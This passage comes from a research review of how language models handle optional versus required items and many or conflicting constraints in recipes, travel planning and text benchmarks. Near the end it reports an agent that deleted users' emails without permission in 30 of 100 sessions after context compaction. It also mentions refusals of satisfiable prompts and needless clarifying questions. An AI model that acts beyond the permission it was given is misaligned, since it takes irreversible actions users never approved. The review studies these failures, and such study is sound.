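The scores may also be too high. Beaty and colleagues examined an existing set of 718 stories, each written from three cue words by a person or an OpenAI model. On a five-point creativity scale, human raters gave the stories by people an average of 2.93 and those by GPT-4 an average of 2.94. A GPT model gave the stories by people 3.09 and those by GPT-4 3.92. These ratings measure creativity in general, not how well the cue words fit, but they are a reason to be careful when one language model gives another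 high scores for how it worked in its ten elements.

### Adding is easier than removing

People also have some trouble leaving things out. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), Adams, Converse and colleagues asked participants to strengthen a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single block at one corner. Participants earned a dollar for succeeding, minus ten cents for every block they added. The best solution was to remove the single block so that the roof sat on the wide base below. Only 41% did this, compared with 61% when the instructions mentioned that removing blocks was free.

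Removing blocks was free with or without the reminder, so some people must have failed to think of it, rather than considered and rejected it. Something similar may explain why the models in Lu and colleagues' test, described earlier, dropped an unsuitable preference when a multiple-choice option suggested doing so but kept it when they wrote their own answers.

*More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) tested language models on comparable tasks. In one, the model had to make two Lego towers, one of five bricks and one of four, the same height with as few pieces as possible. Adding a brick works as well as removing one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick in all 1,000 of its answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76% of its valid ones. Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick 98% of the time. When the models had to improve a summary, Mistral 7B usually made it longer, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5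 Sonnet usually made it shorter. A general tendency to add would not produce such different results.

In one of the two food tasks, the model was given a sandwich recipe with bread, ham, cheese, lettuce, mayonnaise and one strange ingredient (banana, chocolate or pineapple), and had to say how it would change the recipe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B removed the strange ingredient every time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in at least 99% of its answers. Santagata and De Nobili still count GPT-3.5 Turbo as biased towards adding, because it often added something else as well, such as mustard. But all three models passed as a test of over-inclusion, because they identified the ingredient that didn't belong when asked what to change.

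No ingredient in the soup task was obviously out of place. The model received 5, 15, 30 or 50 ingredients and had to make any changes necessary to improve the soup, answering in one sentence. The table shows the share of answers that removed at least one ingredient, including answers that also added something.

| Ingredients in the soup | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
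| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0% | 33.5% |
| 30 | 23.1% | 6.8% | 100% |
| 50 | 72.5% | 97.5% | 100% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of a bias. The soup with five ingredients contains vegetable broth, carrots, peas, garlic and seasoning, and most cooks would want to add something. The one with fifteen is a fairly normal vegetable soup. But the one with thirty contains lentils, chickpeas, cabbage, kale, ginger, lemon juice and both basil and cilantro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only added ingredients in 93% of its answers. It didn't regularly remove anything until the soup had fifty ingredients, including mint, tofu, pumpkin and coconut milk.

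The two tasks suggest that these models removed an item when it clashed with the rest, but were much less likely to remove one merely because there was already enough without it. The twelve-ingredient dinner has both kinds of excess, and on this evidence a model should drop the jam more readily than the carrots. But the models date from 2024, and they were asked to revise an existing recipe, which invites changes more than a request for a new dish does. Santagata and De Nobili also did not ask people to improve the same soups, so it's hard to say how much of the pattern is specific to models.

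### Pictures with missing parts

Image generators provide the clearest evidence of omission. In *ConceptMix*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) combined randomly chosen concepts, such as an object, a colour, a number, a texture or a position, and had a language model turn them into a prompt for a picture. A second model then answered one question about the picture for each concept, such as whether there were three cups and whether they were blue. The picture passed only if every answer was yes. DALL·E 3's pictures passed 83% of the time with one concept and 8% of the time with seven.

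A fall of that size looks worse than it is, because a picture fails if it gets even one of the seven concepts wrong. If each concept had an independent 83% chance of success, about 27% of pictures with seven concepts would pass (0.83 to the seventh power). For only 8% to pass, the chance for each concept has to fall to about 70%. On that rough calculation, the average picture contained about five of the seven things the prompt asked for. DALL·E 3 is an old system, and newer ones may well do better.

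ConceptMix doesn't contradict the twelve-ingredient dinner, because an image generator that leaves out a concept is probably trying to include everything and failing. A writer can add jam to a recipe just by writing the word, even if the jam would spoil the sauce. But an image generator has to make the cups blue and not the table, and each extra concept gives it another chance to make a mistake. The models that lost ingredients from long recipe lists may also have been trying to include everything. A model that drops items because it can't keep track of them is as likely to drop the chicken as the jam, so its omissions don't show that it has learned to choose what to leave out.

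### The test that is missing

No published test appears to measure how often current models use every item on a list that the user has explicitly called optional. The closest may be *RecipePrep*, a student project in which Qiu, Yu and colleagues built a recipe generator on GPT-4o and tested it on 20 grocery lists. They required each recipe's ingredients to overlap with the list by more than 70%. The recipe for a list of butter, cantaloupe, salsa, clams, dill and cookies scored 100%, but it is unclear whether it included the cookies.

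The score probably can't show whether the generator used every ingredient it was given. For a list with only meatballs and ribs, the generator added mixed vegetables and brown rice, and the overlap was 50%. This suggests that Qiu and colleagues measured the share of the recipe's ingredients that came from the list, rather than how much of the list was used. If so, a dish of clams and butter would score 100% even if it left out the other four listed ingredients, including the cantaloupe and cookies, and a dish containing all six would get the same score.

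Models can leave things out when the user specifies how many to keep. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose the 20 most useful of 200 constraints for a story. Each model did this 30 times and tended to choose the same constraints. These differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify the model from its choices 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. But the models never wrote the stories, and they were told how many constraints to keep, whereas the user with the full fridge doesn't give a number.

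The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could ask a model for dinners, giving it the same twelve ingredients each time with the words "use all of these", "use whichever of these you like" or "I have these". The researcher would count how many ingredients appear in each dinner and have cooks judge whether each optional one improved it. The researcher would also need to repeat the request with one ingredient removed from the list to see how often the model adds it anyway, because some ingredients, such as onions, appear in many dinners even when nobody mentions them, while others, such as strawberry jam, do not.

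## Can models tell must-haves from nice-to-haves?

A cook may have to use the chicken and spinach but be free to leave out the other ingredients. Several recent tests check whether models can make this distinction by putting requirements and options in the same request. Most of them ask the model to choose something, such as a hotel room, rather than write something. A recipe can include every ingredient on a list, but there may be no single room that meets every wish, so a model that treats every wish as compulsory may reject every room.

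A model *over-constrains* a request when it treats an option as a requirement, and *under-constrains* it when it ignores a requirement or treats one as an option. Over-constraining leads to over-inclusion when the answer has room for everything. These tests therefore examine one possible cause of the twelve-ingredient dinner, but they provide little evidence of how often models produce it.

### Choosing from a screenshot

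FTF-Bench, the benchmark Ju and colleagues built for *First Things First*, has more than 3,500 requests, each paired with a screenshot from a shopping, booking, or map and ride-hailing app. The model has to pick one of the candidates on the screen. For some requests, only one candidate meets all the must-haves. For others, several do, and the model should use the user's nice-to-haves to choose between them. For the rest, none does, and the model should say so instead of picking one.

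The rule for finding the correct answer has two steps. The first keeps the candidates that meet every must-have:

S⁺ = {o : sat(o, r) = 1 for every must-have r}

Here sat(o, r) is 1 if candidate o meets requirement r and 0 if it doesn't. If S⁺ is empty, the model should decline, and if it has one member, that is the answer. If it has several, the second step goes through the nice-to-haves in order of priority, starting from S₀ = S⁺ and keeping the candidates that meet each one:

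Sₖ = {o in Sₖ₋₁ : sat(o, rₖ) = 1}

In the hotel example from the first section, the price limit and space for two are must-haves, and the rating is a nice-to-have. Three rooms meet both must-haves, so S⁺ has three members. If none of the three has the requested rating and the model treats the rating as a third must-have, S⁺ becomes empty and the model reports that no room exists.

The formula for the second step would have the same problem: if none of the three rooms reaches the rating, filtering by it leaves no rooms. Ju and colleagues' instructions to the models avoid this by comparing candidates. A product that meets wishes 1, 2 and 3 beats one that meets 1, 2, 4 and 5, and products that all miss a wish tie on it. A nice-to-have can then decide between acceptable candidates but can't rule them all out.

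Another example shows under-constraining. A user needs a king bed and space for four, and would like a balcony and a partial ocean view. No room has both a king bed and space for four, but the model recommends one with two double beds, a balcony and the view, and says it fully meets the request. Many of the requests were designed to invite this mistake, with a wrong candidate that meets more of the important wishes than the right one does.

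### Does labelling the requirements help?

Ju and colleagues tested each model on two versions of the requests. The plain version was written as a user might write it, in conversational language, and the labelled version listed the must-haves and nice-to-haves separately. If a model's mistakes come from confusing must-haves with nice-to-haves, the labels should remove most of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to plain requests, then to labelled ones.

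| Model | One valid candidate | Several | None | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.9 → 88.9 | 82.3 → 84.2 | 78.6 → 81.7 | 81.8 → 84.3 |
| GPT-5 | 85.2 → 83.6 | 78.1 → 80.7 | 80.2 → 83.0 | 80.9 → 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.8 → 71.3 | 35.1 → 74.8 | 29.6 → 83.1 | 34.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3 → 70.7 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 50.6 → 53.1 | 66.6 → 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0 → 61.2 | 20.1 → 58.3 | 18.6 → 47.6 | 21.1 → 57.7 |

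Of the three open Qwen models tested, the largest (72B) gained 43 points from the labels, while the middle one (7B) gained about one. Ju and colleagues say this is because the 72B model follows the surface of the request too closely and treats optional wishes as mandatory, whereas the 7B model can't reliably tell the two apart.

The scores don't fit that explanation of the 72B model very well. A model that treats nice-to-haves as must-haves should decline too often, so it should do very well when there is no valid candidate, because adding conditions can't make an unsuitable room suitable. But the 72B model got only 29.6% of those requests right, its worst result of the three. Most of its errors there must be of another kind, such as recommending a room that fails a must-have or giving an answer in an unusable form. The paper's appendix on errors also points towards models enforcing too few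 conditions, since it reports that they "frequently" failed must-haves and "sometimes" treated nice-to-haves as mandatory.

The 7B model's results give another reason for doubt. It answered 21.1% of the plain requests correctly on the whole benchmark, but 39.8% on a random tenth that Ju and colleagues set aside for their training experiments. That sample has about 350 requests, so chance would rarely move the score by more than five points, and the scores of the three other models in that comparison moved by only one to three. Something besides the requests probably differed between the two runs. If so, it may have lowered the 72B model's score as well. The labelled version also replaces a chatty message with a tidy list, which could help a model for reasons unrelated to priorities.

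For the proprietary models, the gaps are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.5 points from the labels, and GPT-5 did slightly worse with them when there was one valid candidate. So not every model from 2025 has much trouble telling must-haves from nice-to-haves, and Ju and colleagues didn't test newer ones. Feng and colleagues' results, described earlier, look much worse, with models of the same generation rarely recognizing that they should ignore a stored preference. But those models had to work out from the situation that a preference didn't apply, whereas the user in FTF-Bench says what is merely preferable.

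### Training a model to sort requirements

Ju and colleagues also trained models to make the distinction, using a method they call FTF-RL. The model first sorts the user's conditions into must-haves and nice-to-haves, then reasons about the candidates and gives an answer. Training rewards it for following the output format, for giving the correct answer (as judged by another model) and for sorting the conditions correctly.

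The sorting reward uses macro-F1, the average of the model's F1 scores for must-haves and nice-to-haves. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of items the model put in that category that belong there) and recall (the share of items belonging there that the model found). A model that labels everything a must-have gets a low reward. If it does this with the three conditions in the hotel example, two of its labels are right, but it scores 0.8 for must-haves and 0 for nice-to-haves, an average of 0.4.

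Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the held-out tenth from 39.8% to 55.8%. The largest gain, from 32.5% to 58.9%, was on requests with several valid candidates, where the model has to use the nice-to-haves to choose among them. On requests with no valid candidate, where the model should decline, its score fell slightly, from 44.3% to 42.6%.

Without the sorting reward, the trained model scored 52.4%, 3.4 points lower than with it. The gap is about twelve requests, so it is weak evidence that rewarding correct sorting helps. Removing the reward for correct answers lowered the score by 7.5 points. Most of the improvement seems to come from practising the task, which still requires the model to treat wishes as optional.

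### Tests without pictures

A model can fail FTF-Bench because it misreads a price in a screenshot. *ASTOR* (Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw, 2026) avoids that problem by using text, and it reports counts of both errors. In its system, Gemini 3.7 Flash turns a request into a mathematical problem, marking each condition as hard or soft, and a solver then finds the best answer. The wording of the travel requests determines the correct marking. "Must" and "need" signal a requirement, "should" and "plan to" a strong preference, and "would like" and "ideally" a weak one.

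The model turned 17 of 124 preferences into requirements (14%), but 11 of those cases were harmless. It turned 5 of 116 requirements into preferences (4%). Some of the mistakes are debatable. In another part of the benchmark, the top wish in one request was called "the one thing we will not trade", and the model made it a requirement, as many people would.

These counts are the best evidence here that a recent model can usually tell requirements from options, at least when the wording is clear. But the output format made the model label each condition as one or the other, and it might do worse when writing freely, as the models in Lu and colleagues' test did.

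When Goel and colleagues gave the system 435 problems that contained almost only requirements, its more common error was leaving something out. Its solution was better than the true optimum in 43 cases, which usually means it had dropped a constraint, and worse in 17.

In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), Li, Lin and colleagues tested newer models on a related skill, deciding whether to act, ask a question or propose relaxing a constraint. The tasks involved allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing apartments or matching pairs. GPT-6 Astra recognized all 720 requests that were impossible as stated. It made 321 wrong decisions in 4,320 tasks, 303 of them when it already had enough information to act. For example, a model doesn't need to ask how a group ranks two apartments if a third is the best choice either way. Claude 5 Sonnet's errors also tended to occur in such cases.

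A missing preference differs from an optional one, but in both cases the model gives weight to something that should not affect the answer. Clearer instructions helped on another set of tasks, in which Li and colleagues paired cases where GPT-6 Astra should act with similar ones where it should not. The model got both right in 77% of the pairs under the original instructions and in 98% when the prompt spelled out what each kind of response had to contain.

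### When wishes compete with requirements

In *Flex-TravelPlanner*, Oh, Kim and Oh (2025) tested what a model does when it can't satisfy both a requirement and a preference. They gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B a trip to plan on a fixed budget, then added a wish, such as eating at a certain kind of restaurant a given number of times "if possible". They set the budget too low for the wish, so the model should have dropped the wish. GPT-4o broke the budget in 59% of cases and Llama in 61.9%. Oh and colleagues interpret this as favouring a new preference over an existing requirement.

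The effect of the wish is probably much smaller than those figures suggest, because both models often broke budgets even without one. In the study's other two-step tasks, where the added conditions were requirements and a plan within budget existed, GPT-4o broke the budget 53% of the time and Llama 55%. The comparison is rough because the requests were different, but it suggests that the optional wish added only six or seven percentage points.

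Agents that search for travel deals tend to neglect what users would like but don't require. In Qin, Bai and colleagues' *COMPASS* (2025), the agent talks to a simulated user and searches a database of hotels, flights and hiking permits. Some users want the lowest price or the best rating, and others want as many features as possible from an optional list. The agents met the requirements in 70% to 90% of tasks but found one of the best available plans in only 20% to 60%. Qin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to too little searching. An agent has to look through many offers to find a pet-friendly hotel with a pool, but it may stop at the first acceptable offer.

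Most instruction-following benchmarks treat every constraint as binding, so they can't reward a model for correctly dropping one. The coding benchmark *ANCHOR* (2026) is an exception. Some of its tasks contain two conflicting instructions and a rule about which takes priority, and the model passes that part if it follows the more important one, whether or not it follows the other.

### Do words like "must" and "may" settle it?

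A model's judgment of whether something is required can depend more on the wording than on the situation. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) tested small open models on sentences containing "must" or "have to" and on versions with weaker words such as "want" or "suggest". With the weaker words, the models were much less likely to judge that there was an obligation, even when the context clearly created one.

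Labelling items as required or optional isn't enough to fix the problem. *One Step at a Time* (2026) rewrote workplace procedures using the keywords of internet standards, in which MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY an option. The rewrite also specified which tool to use at each step, the thresholds for decisions and how to handle unusual cases. DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%, but in early experiments, inserting the keywords alone had made almost no difference. For a list of ingredients, the equivalent would be to call an item optional and also say when it belongs in the dish ("add the juice only if you're making a sauce that needs it").

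### Letting users mark the difference

*U-Define* has the user decide whether each rule for a plan is hard or soft. The system translates the hard rules into logic and checks the plan against them with formal verification software. An LLM judge rates how well the plan fits the soft ones. Instruction-following research sometimes uses "soft constraint" differently. In Ren, Zeng and colleagues' *Step-by-Step Mastery* (2025), it means a constraint that the model must follow but that a program can't easily check, such as a writing style.

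In the first of two studies, twelve people planned a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party with four versions of the system. They rated the full version as more useful and satisfying than both the version with neither kind of rule and the version with only hard rules. One problem with hard rules was that each check took about three minutes. Ratings for the version with only soft rules did not differ significantly from those for the full version, but participants had to make more corrections when using it.

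Five participants moved a wish into the hard category after a plan failed to satisfy it. They called it a requirement to get the system to act on it, though it was no more necessary than before. Developers who wrote "CRITICAL: You MUST" in prompts for older models did much the same. A model that takes such labels literally will read the request correctly but over-constrain it.

The second study had six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grants accountant, plan tasks from their own work. They relied mostly on hard rules and often left the soft ones blank. They had trouble remembering and typing in everything the system needed. For example, it scheduled a full week for installing a toilet because nobody had entered that the job usually takes a day. Having users label every item can prevent some misreadings, but it is a lot of work for them and depends on their thinking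 of everything in advance.

People also change their minds about what they need. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) drew on interviews with travellers and travel agents. It found that people revise and negotiate their constraints and preferences as they plan, while current AI tools often treat these as fixed. A traveller who insists on a sea view may give it up after seeing the prices, and the model then has to stop treating the view as a requirement.

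## What happens when there are many constraints, or when they cannot all be met?

Typical instruction-following tests attach constraints to a task, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a tone, and check how many of them the answer satisfies. The model can't choose to drop a constraint, as a traveller might give up a sea view after seeing the prices. These tests are the main source of figures on what models do as more constraints are added to a prompt, though their designers were nearly always looking for omissions.

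### How the tests keep score

IFEval, released in 2023, made this kind of test popular. It has 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, and its prompts typically contain one to three. FollowBench, from 2024, adds constraints to a request one at a time, up to five, and uses GPT-4 to judge those that a program can't check. InfoBench, also from 2024, breaks each request into yes-or-no questions and reports the share that an answer passes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports that GPT-4 passed about 89% of these questions and that models did worst on those about numbers and wording.

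The best models now score almost perfectly on IFEval, so the benchmarks of 2026 use more constraints. They usually report two results. The *per-constraint pass rate* is the share of all constraints that the answers satisfy, and the *joint success rate* is the share of answers that satisfy every one of their constraints. For m answers with k constraints each, let sᵢⱼ be 1 if answer i satisfies constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

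per-constraint pass rate = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

joint success rate = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

The product in the second formula is 1 only when all k values are 1, so a single unmet constraint makes it 0. If one answer satisfies all four of its constraints and another satisfies three of its four, the per-constraint pass rate is 7/8, or 87.5%, and the joint success rate is 50%.

Unlike FTF-Bench, these benchmarks treat every constraint as a requirement and give no credit for leaving out an unneeded item, so a high score doesn't show that a model avoids over-inclusion. They can still show which constraints a model drops when it can't meet them all, and whether trying to meet them all makes the rest of the answer worse.

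### From one constraint to twelve

Each task in Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, is to write a short text on a given topic under one to twelve constraints, drawn at random from 36 types. One example is an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight letters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The software discards combinations it detects as contradictory, which are about 98% of those with twelve constraints. Programs check every answer, so the results don't depend on an LLM judge.

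Across 15 models, the per-constraint pass rate P for k constraints closely followed

P(k) = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Each added constraint reduces the model's rate to about 92% of its previous value. Starting from 72.0% with one constraint, the formula gives 72.0% × 0.922⁷ = 40.8% for eight, and the measured rate was 40.7%. Only 5.7% of the answers satisfied all eight constraints.

GPT-5.5 did best by a wide margin. It met 98.4% of constraints when there was one and 80.2% when there were eight. Its joint success rate first fell below 50% at seven constraints, while for 12 of the 15 models the rate fell below 50% at three or fewer. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, which would presumably stay above 50% with more constraints than GPT-5.5 did.

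When prompts contained many constraints, models' success rates fell much more for some types of constraint than for others. Models included the required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 80% of the time across all prompts. They wrote the right number of sentences 100% of the time when that was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time across all prompts. Required words are the benchmark's closest equivalent to a list of ingredients, and they were among the constraints that models kept meeting most often. A model given too many constraints is more likely to write the wrong number of sentences than to leave out a required word such as "carbon". It might still leave out ingredients from a much longer list, as models did in the 2024 recipe test.

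### Why the joint rate beats the simple product

Most of the gap between 40.7% and 5.7% arises because the first figure is the average rate for single constraints, while the second requires a model to meet all eight. But if a model had a 40.7% chance of meeting each constraint, and success on one made no difference to the others, its chance of meeting all eight would be only 0.407⁸, or about 0.08%. The observed rate is about 75 times higher.

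Averaging over unequal models accounts for part of the difference. GPT-5.5's rate of 80.2% gives 0.802⁸, or 17%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of 12.1% gives almost zero. Doing this calculation for each of the 15 models and then averaging gives about 1.5%.

Most of what remains comes from failures that occur together. Suppose ten answers each have two constraints, and five of them meet each constraint. If the successes fall at random, two or three answers will meet both. If the same five meet both, the joint success rate is 50%, although the pass rate for each constraint hasn't changed. In Vasileva's data, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also fails any other constraint that depends on that number. An answer that refuses the task fails nearly every constraint, and on prompts whose constraints could all be met, about half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro were refusals.

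Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, found that all 14 models they tested beat the simple product, by about 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 points with three. They attribute this to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet, which concentrates the failures in the same answers.

Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent because the average correlation between two constraints is only 0.067. That is fair for a typical pair, but eight constraints make 28 pairs, and small correlations add up. Either way, a model can reliably meet all eight constraints only by getting better at each one. Asking three of the models to plan before writing didn't help. The same three gained at most one or two constraints from revising their answers, and three other models gained one or two when they had five attempts at each prompt.

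### Does each constraint become harder to meet?

Xu and colleagues found the same steep fall in joint success, but the per-constraint pass rate did not fall steadily. Each of their prompts is a conversation of four to ten user turns in which the user states one to three formatting constraints, and the final reply must satisfy all of them. In one, the user asks for a poem, later adds that every sentence must start with the last word of the previous one, and then asks for another revision without repeating the rule. The table compares average rates from this test with those from Vasileva's formula.

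| Constraints | Per-constraint, Vasileva | Per-constraint, Xu and colleagues | Joint, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 66.4% | 40.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 61.2% | 37.6% | 12.5% |

The way Xu and colleagues chose their tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. They kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied all its constraints at least once in eight attempts. Tasks with three constraints have more chances to fail that test, so those that remain will tend to have easier or more compatible constraints. This would hide any decline and could even produce a small rise, like the one from 33.4% to 40.1%. Some constraint types also never appear with others, because they leave no room for anything else in the answer, so the tasks with one constraint contain a different mix of types from the start.

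Vasileva's software removes only logically impossible combinations and keeps each constraint's settings the same, and the average difficulty nearly the same, at every level, so it is the better test of whether crowding itself does harm. However, it gave most models only 4,096 tokens for their reasoning and answer together. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when it received 16,384, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate fell much more slowly when it had more tokens. Some of the decline may come from models running out of tokens for reasoning, which would matter more as the constraints accumulate.

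The two studies also overlap only at low numbers of constraints. In Vasileva's test, Claude Opus 4.7's per-constraint pass rate rose from 78.9% to 84.8% over the first three constraints, then fell to 66.3% at eight. In a second set of tasks, Xu and colleagues used up to twenty rubric items, such as keeping a tour guide's persona. Models met about 93% of the items in tasks with seven to nine, and 84% in tasks with fifteen to twenty. The last group had only 24 tasks, but the drop suggests that a pass rate that is flat up to three constraints may not stay flat up to twenty.

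### Constraints over a long conversation

Models can also become less likely to follow a constraint as a conversation goes on. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using constraints collected from real chats, such as answering without pronouns. An LLM judge checked every reply against all the constraints then in force. Between the first turn and the last, the average share of successful replies fell by 26% when one constraint was stated at the beginning and by 38% when three were.

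The fall was 63% when the user began with one constraint and added two more later. Much of that fall occurred because the first reply had to meet only one constraint and the last had to meet three. But once all three were in force, models still did worse than when they had received them together at the start. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the strongest model tested, lost up to 12% with a single constraint and 40% when constraints accumulated.

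Xu and colleagues saw no such effect between four and ten turns, and models satisfied constraints from the first message as often as recent ones. Fifty turns is far longer, so the results are compatible. It may also matter who wrote the earlier replies. In Xu and colleagues' test, a strong model had written them in advance, and the tested model supplied only the last one. In Canaverde and colleagues' test, the model continued from its own earlier replies, so after its first mistake the conversation contained an example of the wrong behaviour.

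Replacing the old constraint with a new one returned success to about its first-turn level, so a fresh statement of what the user wants seems to help. Someone who began a long conversation about meals with "no need to use everything" might benefit from repeating it, though nobody has tested that instruction.

### When two demands contradict each other

Vasileva also gave the models 444 prompts whose constraints couldn't all be met. The paper calls all of these deliberate, but the 19 kinds of contradiction it lists, with three versions each, account for only 57. The rest seem to be random combinations that turned out to be impossible, and the paper analyses them separately.

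When instructions contradict each other, models do not always favor the one that asks them to include something. One of the designed contradictions requires the word "telephone" and forbids the letter "e". In conflicts of this kind, models included the required words in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the ban on the letter in 0% to 7%. But when a prompt banned digits and also demanded numbers written as digits, they obeyed the ban in 84% to 91% of cases and the demand in 0% to 4%.

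Vasileva derives two rules from these results. When demands conflict, models keep a concrete inclusion over an abstract ban, and they keep a prohibition over a requirement. The first rule favors including something and the second favors leaving it out, so neither can describe what models do in general. A simpler explanation is that models keep whichever demand is easier for them. The table shows how often models met each demand when it was the only one, and how often they met it when it conflicted with the other.

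| Demand that survived more often | Demand that lost | Success alone | Success in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include certain words | Avoid a letter they contain | 98% and 47% | 73–100% and 0–7% |
| Use no digits | Include integers with a given sum | 99% and 49% | 84–91% and 0% |
| Alternate short and long sentences | Make sentences steadily longer or shorter | 87% and 52% | 56% and 7% |
| Begin each sentence with the last word of the one before | Never repeat a word | 86% and 47% | 62% and 2% |
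| Put animals such as rabbits and ravens in order | Avoid the letter "r" | 65% and 47% | 33% and 7% |

In all five conflicts, the constraint that models met more often on its own was also the one they met more often when the two conflicted. Vasileva suggests that the last two results might reflect something like sunk costs, with the model keeping the constraint that took more planning. But each of those two results rests on only three prompts, and the difference in difficulty between the constraints is enough to explain them.

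The remaining impossible prompts, in which several constraints compete, fit the same pattern. Models obeyed bans on a particular word 90% to 100% of the time, included required words 53% to 73% of the time, and met exact character counts 0% to 7% of the time. If models generally favoured inclusion, they should have included required words more often than they obeyed bans. They obeyed the bans more often because leaving out one named word is very easy.

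The all-or-nothing scoring may also make the models look more careless about the letter ban than they were. An answer in which "telephone" is the only word with an "e" counts as abandoning the ban, just like an answer that ignores the ban entirely. Yet the first answer is arguably the best reply possible, short of telling the user about the contradiction.

These results therefore suggest that models prefer what is easy, but they are poor evidence that models prefer to include items. In the dinner example, mentioning strawberry jam in a recipe is about as easy as working "telephone" into an essay, so a model has little reason to drop the jam even when the list is crowded. It would more likely lose track of a cooking time or a limit on the number of steps.

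*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) found mixed results when it tested how well ten models followed constraints in responding to short videos. In prompts with at most three constraints, the models obeyed instructions to exclude some content 35% of the time and instructions to include some content 57% of the time. With six or more constraints, the figures were 53% and 47%. The prompts with fewer constraints hint at a lean towards inclusion, but those with more show the reverse. The two groups also use different videos and requests, so the number of constraints may not explain the change. When given contradictory instructions, the models usually carried out a part that looked feasible and did not mention the conflict.

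### When the constraints spoil the answer

An answer can satisfy every constraint and still fail at what the user wanted. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured this with problems that a model had already solved. They first ran a model on maths problems, questions that require combining several facts, and programming tasks, and kept those it got right. They then extracted five constraints from each correct answer, covering its length, keywords, method, style and structure, added them to the original prompt, and ran the model again. The *SustainScore* is

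tasks solved both without and with the constraints / tasks solved without them

The constraints come from the model's own correct answer, so the model could satisfy them by giving that answer again, and a perfectly consistent model would score 100%. A person checked 200 of the constraints and found that 195 matched the answers they came from.

None of the 21 models did. The table shows four of them.

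| Model | Maths | Multi-fact questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

In one maths problem, the task was to find how many crabs three people own in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had to write at least 18 sentences, use headings, follow a certain method and avoid the word "metal". It correctly worked out that the three people own 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but added these to get 86 instead of 122, then checked everything except the sum. The ban on "metal" was irrelevant to the problem, and the model would have avoided the word without trying.

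Longer prompts can cause mistakes too, so Qi and colleagues ran a control on the maths problems. They padded the original wording to the length of the constrained prompt without adding any constraint. Six models then solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 86.5% to 91.3% under the constraints. The loss from padding averaged 5.4 percentage points, which the researchers call negligible, but it is about half of the 10.6 points that the same models lost with constraints. On maths, then, the constraints themselves seem to account for around 5 points of the loss, with estimates for individual models from 3 to 8. There is no such control for the other two subjects, where the losses are largest.

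Some of the failures in the programming scores are rather technical. A prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a function called "are_intervals_intersecting" and to include the word "close" in its function or variable names. The model renamed the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting". The logic was right, but the answer failed because the function no longer had the specified name. The model gave the new constraint priority over an older requirement when it could easily have met both by calling a variable "close".

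Required keywords are the constraint most like a list of supplied items. Qi and colleagues asked eight models to solve maths problems while using between 1 and 16 keywords, all taken from the models' own earlier answers. On average, the models satisfied over 94% of the keyword constraints but solved only 84% of the problems. Most of the loss in accuracy came with the first five keywords. The models kept including the keywords even when the solution went wrong, so a benchmark that only counted keywords would have missed these errors. A user who supplies too many ingredients might likewise get a recipe that uses all of them but gives the wrong oven temperature.

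Telling the models to put the correct solution first and the constraints second made little difference. Seven models gave the constraint text more attention in wrong answers than in correct ones, meaning that they gave its tokens more weight when choosing the next token. This difference grew towards the end of the answer. This is consistent with constraints distracting models from the problem, but a model might also turn back to the constraints because its solution has already gone wrong.

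### Instructions that disappear from the conversation

A model can't follow an instruction it no longer has. When a conversation approaches the limit of what a model can read at once, many systems replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Summaries usually keep the goal and the state of the work. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens during this step to *side constraints*, their term for instructions about how to do a task that stay in force as it continues.

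In the first experiment, a user asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions.

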